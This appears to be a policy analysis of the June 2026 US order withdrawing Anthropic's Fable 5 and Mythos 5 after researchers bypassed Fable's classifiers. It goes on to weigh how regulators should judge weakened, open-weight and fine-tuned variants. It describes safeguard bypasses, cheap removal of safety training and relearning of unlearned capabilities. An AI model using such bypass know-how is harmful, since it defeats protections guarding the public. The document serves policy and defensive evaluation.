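A developer that keeps a model's weights can withdraw the model if its safeguards turn out to be weaker than expected. In June 2026, the American government made Anthropic withdraw both Claude Fable 5, the variant it had weakened for public use, and the full model, Mythos 5. The dispute lasted 18 days and raised the question of whether to judge a weakened variant by what its users can get from it or by what the underlying model could do without its safeguards.

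### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either of them. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

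The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report, describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but helped repair it.

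The government considered this serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. An unnamed official gave another reason, saying the model should be locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios, repeated in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). In July, the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

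More than 100 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. According to SC Media, they called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and pointed out that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and a freely downloadable Kimi model could do the same kind of code review. Anthropic's later tests supported this point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack.

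These tests show that Amazon's researchers hadn't reached the abilities Anthropic was trying to withhold, but not that those abilities are ordinary. Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 at building complete exploits, so the letter's description "not uniquely good" is fair for finding flaws but too dismissive for exploiting them.

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable stayed in place. For a few days, some organisations could use the full model while nobody could use the weakened one. That makes sense only if the government trusted the vetted users more than it trusted Fable's classifiers.

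On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the government shut Fable down, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

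The controls were lifted conditionally, with Anthropic promising to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls and set no criteria for doing so. Since September, Anthropic has let all Fable users search source code for flaws, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do.

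### Judging the release or the model beneath it

Fable and Mythos run on the same underlying model. An ordinary Fable user gets roughly the hacking ability of the fallback model, but would get that of Mythos 5 if the classifiers failed. A regulator could judge Fable by either level of ability. The June order treated the two products alike.

Whether the law allows this depends on what exactly the government is controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights, its dangerous outputs and any access to the running model. These lead to different answers for a weakened variant:

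- If the controlled item is the **weights**, Fable and Mythos are the same item. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so the control would reach the company's foreign staff and not its customers.
- If it is the **outputs**, the variants differ exactly as much as the classifiers make them differ.
- If it is **access**, the government can block both and treat the safeguards as a reason to grant a licence or refuse one.

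The government chose to control access, which was new. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export when nobody transfers the technology or the source code. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown sees it as a sign that Congress thought the Commerce Department lacked this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

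Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a defense the department could raise, that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology because a user who collects enough answers can train a copy. The essay doubts this because of how export law treats object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously work back from object code to the human-readable source code, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still exclude object code.

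The technical evidence also only partly supports the distillation argument. Copying does transfer ability, but it takes a great many answers and improves the copier's own model rather than reproducing Fable. It also works worst on hacking, the subject that worried the government, because Fable's classifiers degrade its answers there.

For a hosted model, it seems right to judge the variant as released, provided skilled people have tried hard to get past its safeguards. The underlying model still matters, because it determines how bad a failure would be and how well the developer must guard the weights. Anthropic has offered the government early access to its strongest models and, separately, to their safeguards, which would let the government judge both the underlying model and the released variant.

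One successful bypass shouldn't count as the failure of the whole system. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and its current proposal scores a bypass on four things:

1. how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available
2. how many different offensive tasks it works for
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
4. how easily other people could find it

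Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first, since much weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic benefits from a scale that makes the June incident look minor, but a regulator still needs a scale of this kind. Anthropic expects people to keep finding bypasses, and an agency that withdrew a model after each one would withdraw every model.

### What the written rules count

Most written rules classify models by how much computing was used to train them. That amount is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of whether a developer has weakened a model or someone else has strengthened it again.

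The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an American rule issued in January 2025, put the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations on the export control list. Fine-tuning counted towards that total, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains, so a developer couldn't get a model off the list by training it to unlearn a subject, which would only add to the total.

The rule exempted open weights completely. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a closed model built on an open one needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of most of the text, adds that foreign-made weights remained controlled after fine-tuning, but that the rule did not restrict API access or deliberate publication. A closed model with its biology knowledge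 filtered out therefore needed the same licence as a full model of the same size, and neither needed a licence once its developer had published it.

This rule has not been formally rescinded, although people often say it has. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft that would have rescinded parts of it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A year after the announcement, Congress's audit office found that the department had not finished replacing the rule and that its text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

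The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest setting that threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model. Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the most dangerous modifications need hardly any computing.

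In the recovery experiments, Shilov and colleagues' models relearned biology with about 2.5% as many tokens as pretraining used, and most other teams needed less than 0.5%. Someone could therefore restore a removed capability many times over without coming near the European threshold or the 25% in the American rule. Neither rule was primarily meant to catch this kind of retraining, and a government can't use either threshold to tell when a weakened model has stopped being weak.

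The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code directs developers of open models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because open models are hard to monitor after release. This puts the main effort before release, which is the right time because the developer can still decide not to publish.

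New York came closest to regulating models by their origin. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models distilled from them using more than $5 million of computing. A small model could therefore be covered because it was distilled from a large one.

The law probably no longer contains that clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the substantially rewritten version that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that the final text adopts California's definition of which models are covered. That definition is based on the computing used in training, so a distilled model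 would count only if its own training passed the threshold, which a small model's training never will.

The lost clause was imperfect. It would have treated a model distilled to leave out weapons biology the same as one distilled to copy everything, and $5 million is far more than it costs to add a missing subject to an existing model. New York's governor did acknowledge the problem of modified models in a memo accompanying the original law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if an outsider has altered a model that is later involved in an incident, the memo allows the developer's report to describe the limits of what the developer knows. If the model's weights are open, the developer may know very little.

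### Why tiers are worth having

Tiered access doesn't need a perfect weakened variant. Most users have no interest in building weapons or breaking into networks, and most of those who do will give up before spending a thousand hours trying to get past a classifier. On a hosted service, each of them has to get past the safeguards separately, and the developer can monitor their attempts and fix any weaknesses they find.

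Tiered access also gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model published in November, did about as well on AISI's simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders with the full model find and fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers get an equally good model after five months, 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the flaws are left, compared with 64% after two months. The real figures depend on how quickly people install the fixes and whether attackers look for the same flaws, but the many flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox suggest the benefit is real.

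The delay is worth much less if defenders can't use the full model in the meantime. The worst feature of the June order was that it took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from organisations using it for defence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that a ban on foreign users also shuts out allied governments' AI safety institutes. Britain's AISI is one of the few outside bodies that had tested Fable's safeguards, so the ban excluded some of the people best able to find the weak safeguards it was meant to protect against.

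*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a permanent system with three tiers. Anyone could download deliberately limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, under controls that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, always through a hosted service or a similar arrangement. An independent body would assess each model's capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these required. If people could remove the model's safeguards, it might move up a tier until the developer produced better evidence.

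This last provision is the most valuable part of the proposal, because it requires developers to demonstrate that the weakening lasts. The bottom tier is riskier. A small model that is bad at everything should be safe to publish, but a large model with one dangerous subject missing may not be, because it keeps the general ability that makes the subject easier to relearn or look up.

Özcan and colleagues suggest two options between a hosted service and full publication. Credentialed researchers could apply to download a sensitive model's weights, much as they now apply for medical data from the UK Biobank, or they could work with the model in a closed environment without handling the weights. The closed environment seems clearly better for a model with a dangerous capability, because a leaked model permanently gives everyone that capability, while a leaked medical dataset harms the people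 in it.

### Treating open weights as the full model

A simple policy would be to assume that any model with published weights has every capability its developer tried to remove. This assumption is plainly correct if the developer relied on classifiers, which a downloader can leave out, or on trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. The assumption is close to correct for ordinary unlearning, because a little fine-tuning has often brought the knowledge back.

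The assumption also makes sense because publication can't be reversed. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have achieved nothing. The lawyer Katherine Forrest argues more generally in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026) that action after a release won't always work for open models. Since nobody can yet prove that a removed capability will stay removed, a regulator who accepts a developer's claim of tamper resistance is betting that no later attacker will do better than the developer's testers.

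But the policy would discourage developers from filtering their training data, which is the one thing that seems to help. Filtering costs money and reduces a model's general ability somewhat, so developers have little reason to do it if the regulator will treat filtered and unfiltered models the same. More open models would then be released unfiltered. The policy is also too strict on well-filtered models, because anyone restoring a filtered language model has to find the right texts, and that may be hard for truly dangerous material.

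A presumption that the developer can rebut would avoid most of this. The regulator would treat an open-weight variant as the full model unless an outside team, with a stated budget, had tried and failed to restore the capability to a level of concern. The regulator would judge that level by comparing the restored model with those people can already download, regardless of how much of the original gap the team had closed. If the restored model were much better, the presumption would stand even if the developer had filtered the data conscientiously.

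Such a test would be stricter than the tests most developers have described. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss come closest, but OpenAI trained the model and wanted to release it. The test would also need a minimum budget, which the November framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI leaves out.

### The case for openness

Opponents of restriction argue that it burdens defenders and hardly affects attackers. Moussouris thinks no developer can remove the ability described in Amazon's report without making the model worse at repairing software, because finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix are a defender's ordinary work. Her worry has a precedent in a 2013 international agreement, which added export controls on "intrusion software" in wording so broad that it also covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris and other experts spent years negotiating exemptions.

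Her argument is strong for finding and fixing flaws, and Anthropic has since moved close to her view by opening source-code searches to everyone. It is weaker for the later stages of an attack, because a company can repair its software without a model that chains several flaws together and takes over a machine. A working exploit does, however, sometimes help show which flaws are urgent.

Restrictions can also push users to other models. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (2026), Kahn reports that the June order made customers in Europe, and even in the United States, wary of relying on American models, and that more companies began to discuss open models. The most capable open models were Chinese. A company that switches to an open model can remove any classifiers it has.

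Gomes makes a broader version of this argument on behalf of countries that can't afford to train leading models and depend on open ones. He argues that if governments restrict open models, people will turn to unsupervised channels. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that people evade workplace bans on chatbots, but it doesn't show what they would do if a dangerous model had never been published.

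He also argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, which is fine-tuning. Researchers have removed the safety training from a closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services as well, but they aren't equivalent to open weights, because the company can inspect the data, close the account and delete the altered model.

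Gomes would move the controls into the hardware. Chips would record training runs, and unverified computing would be capped. This might catch someone training a large model from scratch, but it is poorly suited to catching fine-tuning, since the longest run in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip. A cap low enough to stop that would also stop most university research, and it wouldn't affect the chips people already own.

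Research on weakened models provides a better argument for openness. Researchers discovered that RMU and TAR were fragile by downloading models and attacking them. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that with Opus 4.7. If every developer kept its weights private, customers would be safer from relearning, but the public would know much less about which methods work. Governments could reduce that loss by requiring developers to give independent testers fine-tuning access to their closed models.

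### What a regulator would have to test

A method of weakening a model can be adequate on a hosted service but useless in a downloaded model, so a regulator has to test a particular variant under a particular form of access and can't approve a method in general. For a hosted model, the test has to cover the whole service, including any fallback model. For hosted fine-tuning, the testers should submit their own training data as an ordinary customer would and see what the developer accepts. For open weights, they should do whatever the best-equipped likely attacker could do.

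Every test should allow search, supplied documents, repeated attempts and the best available harness. Biology tests should include written answers as well as multiple choice, and hacking tests should include long tasks as well as tasks about isolated flaws. Each test report should state how much computing, data and staff time the testers used, so that readers can compare it with later reports.

Test results go out of date when the developer changes the service, outsiders build better tools, or rivals release stronger models. The best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, depending on the measure, so a quarterly review of hosted variants seems a sensible minimum, and it would also show when a restriction no longer withholds anything. Published weights can't be recalled, but retesting them can warn defenders that a capability has become easier to restore and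 inform the decision about the next release. The intervals in the table are judgements based on these considerations. A regulator with a small staff might start with the first test of each open-weight release, because only that test can still prevent the release.

| How the developer weakened the model | Hosted access | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers around the full model | Judge as released. Try to bypass the classifiers, and test the fallback model | Check that the classifiers still work on a customer's altered copy | Treat as the full model | Constant search for bypasses; full test after each change to the classifiers or the fallback |
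| Training to refuse | Judge as released, after persistent attempts to get an answer | Treat as the full model unless classifiers also guard it | Treat as the full model | Each new version; quarterly while hosted |
| Unlearning | Test written answers and long tasks, with documents supplied | Fine-tune on harmless, related and target material | Treat as the full model unless an outside team fails to restore the capability | Before release; quarterly while hosted; yearly once published |
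| Filtering the training data | Test with search and documents supplied | Fine-tune on the missing subject, and check whether the developer rejects the data | Judge by the level reached after worst-case fine-tuning, and estimate the cost of the data | Before release; quarterly while hosted; yearly once published, and sooner if the missing data becomes public |
| Distillation into fresh weights | As for filtering | As for filtering, and compare with the unlearned teacher | As for filtering | As for filtering |
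| Removable parts | Check that users can't switch the part on | Fine-tune with the part switched off | If the developer deleted the part, judge as for filtering. If the part is present but locked, treat as the full model | As for filtering, and at once if the removed part or a key leaks |
| Leaving a skill out of later training | Test the skill itself, since general training may have supplied it | Reward successful attempts at the skill, and see how fast it improves | Judge by the level reached after worst-case training | Each new version; quarterly while hosted; yearly once published |
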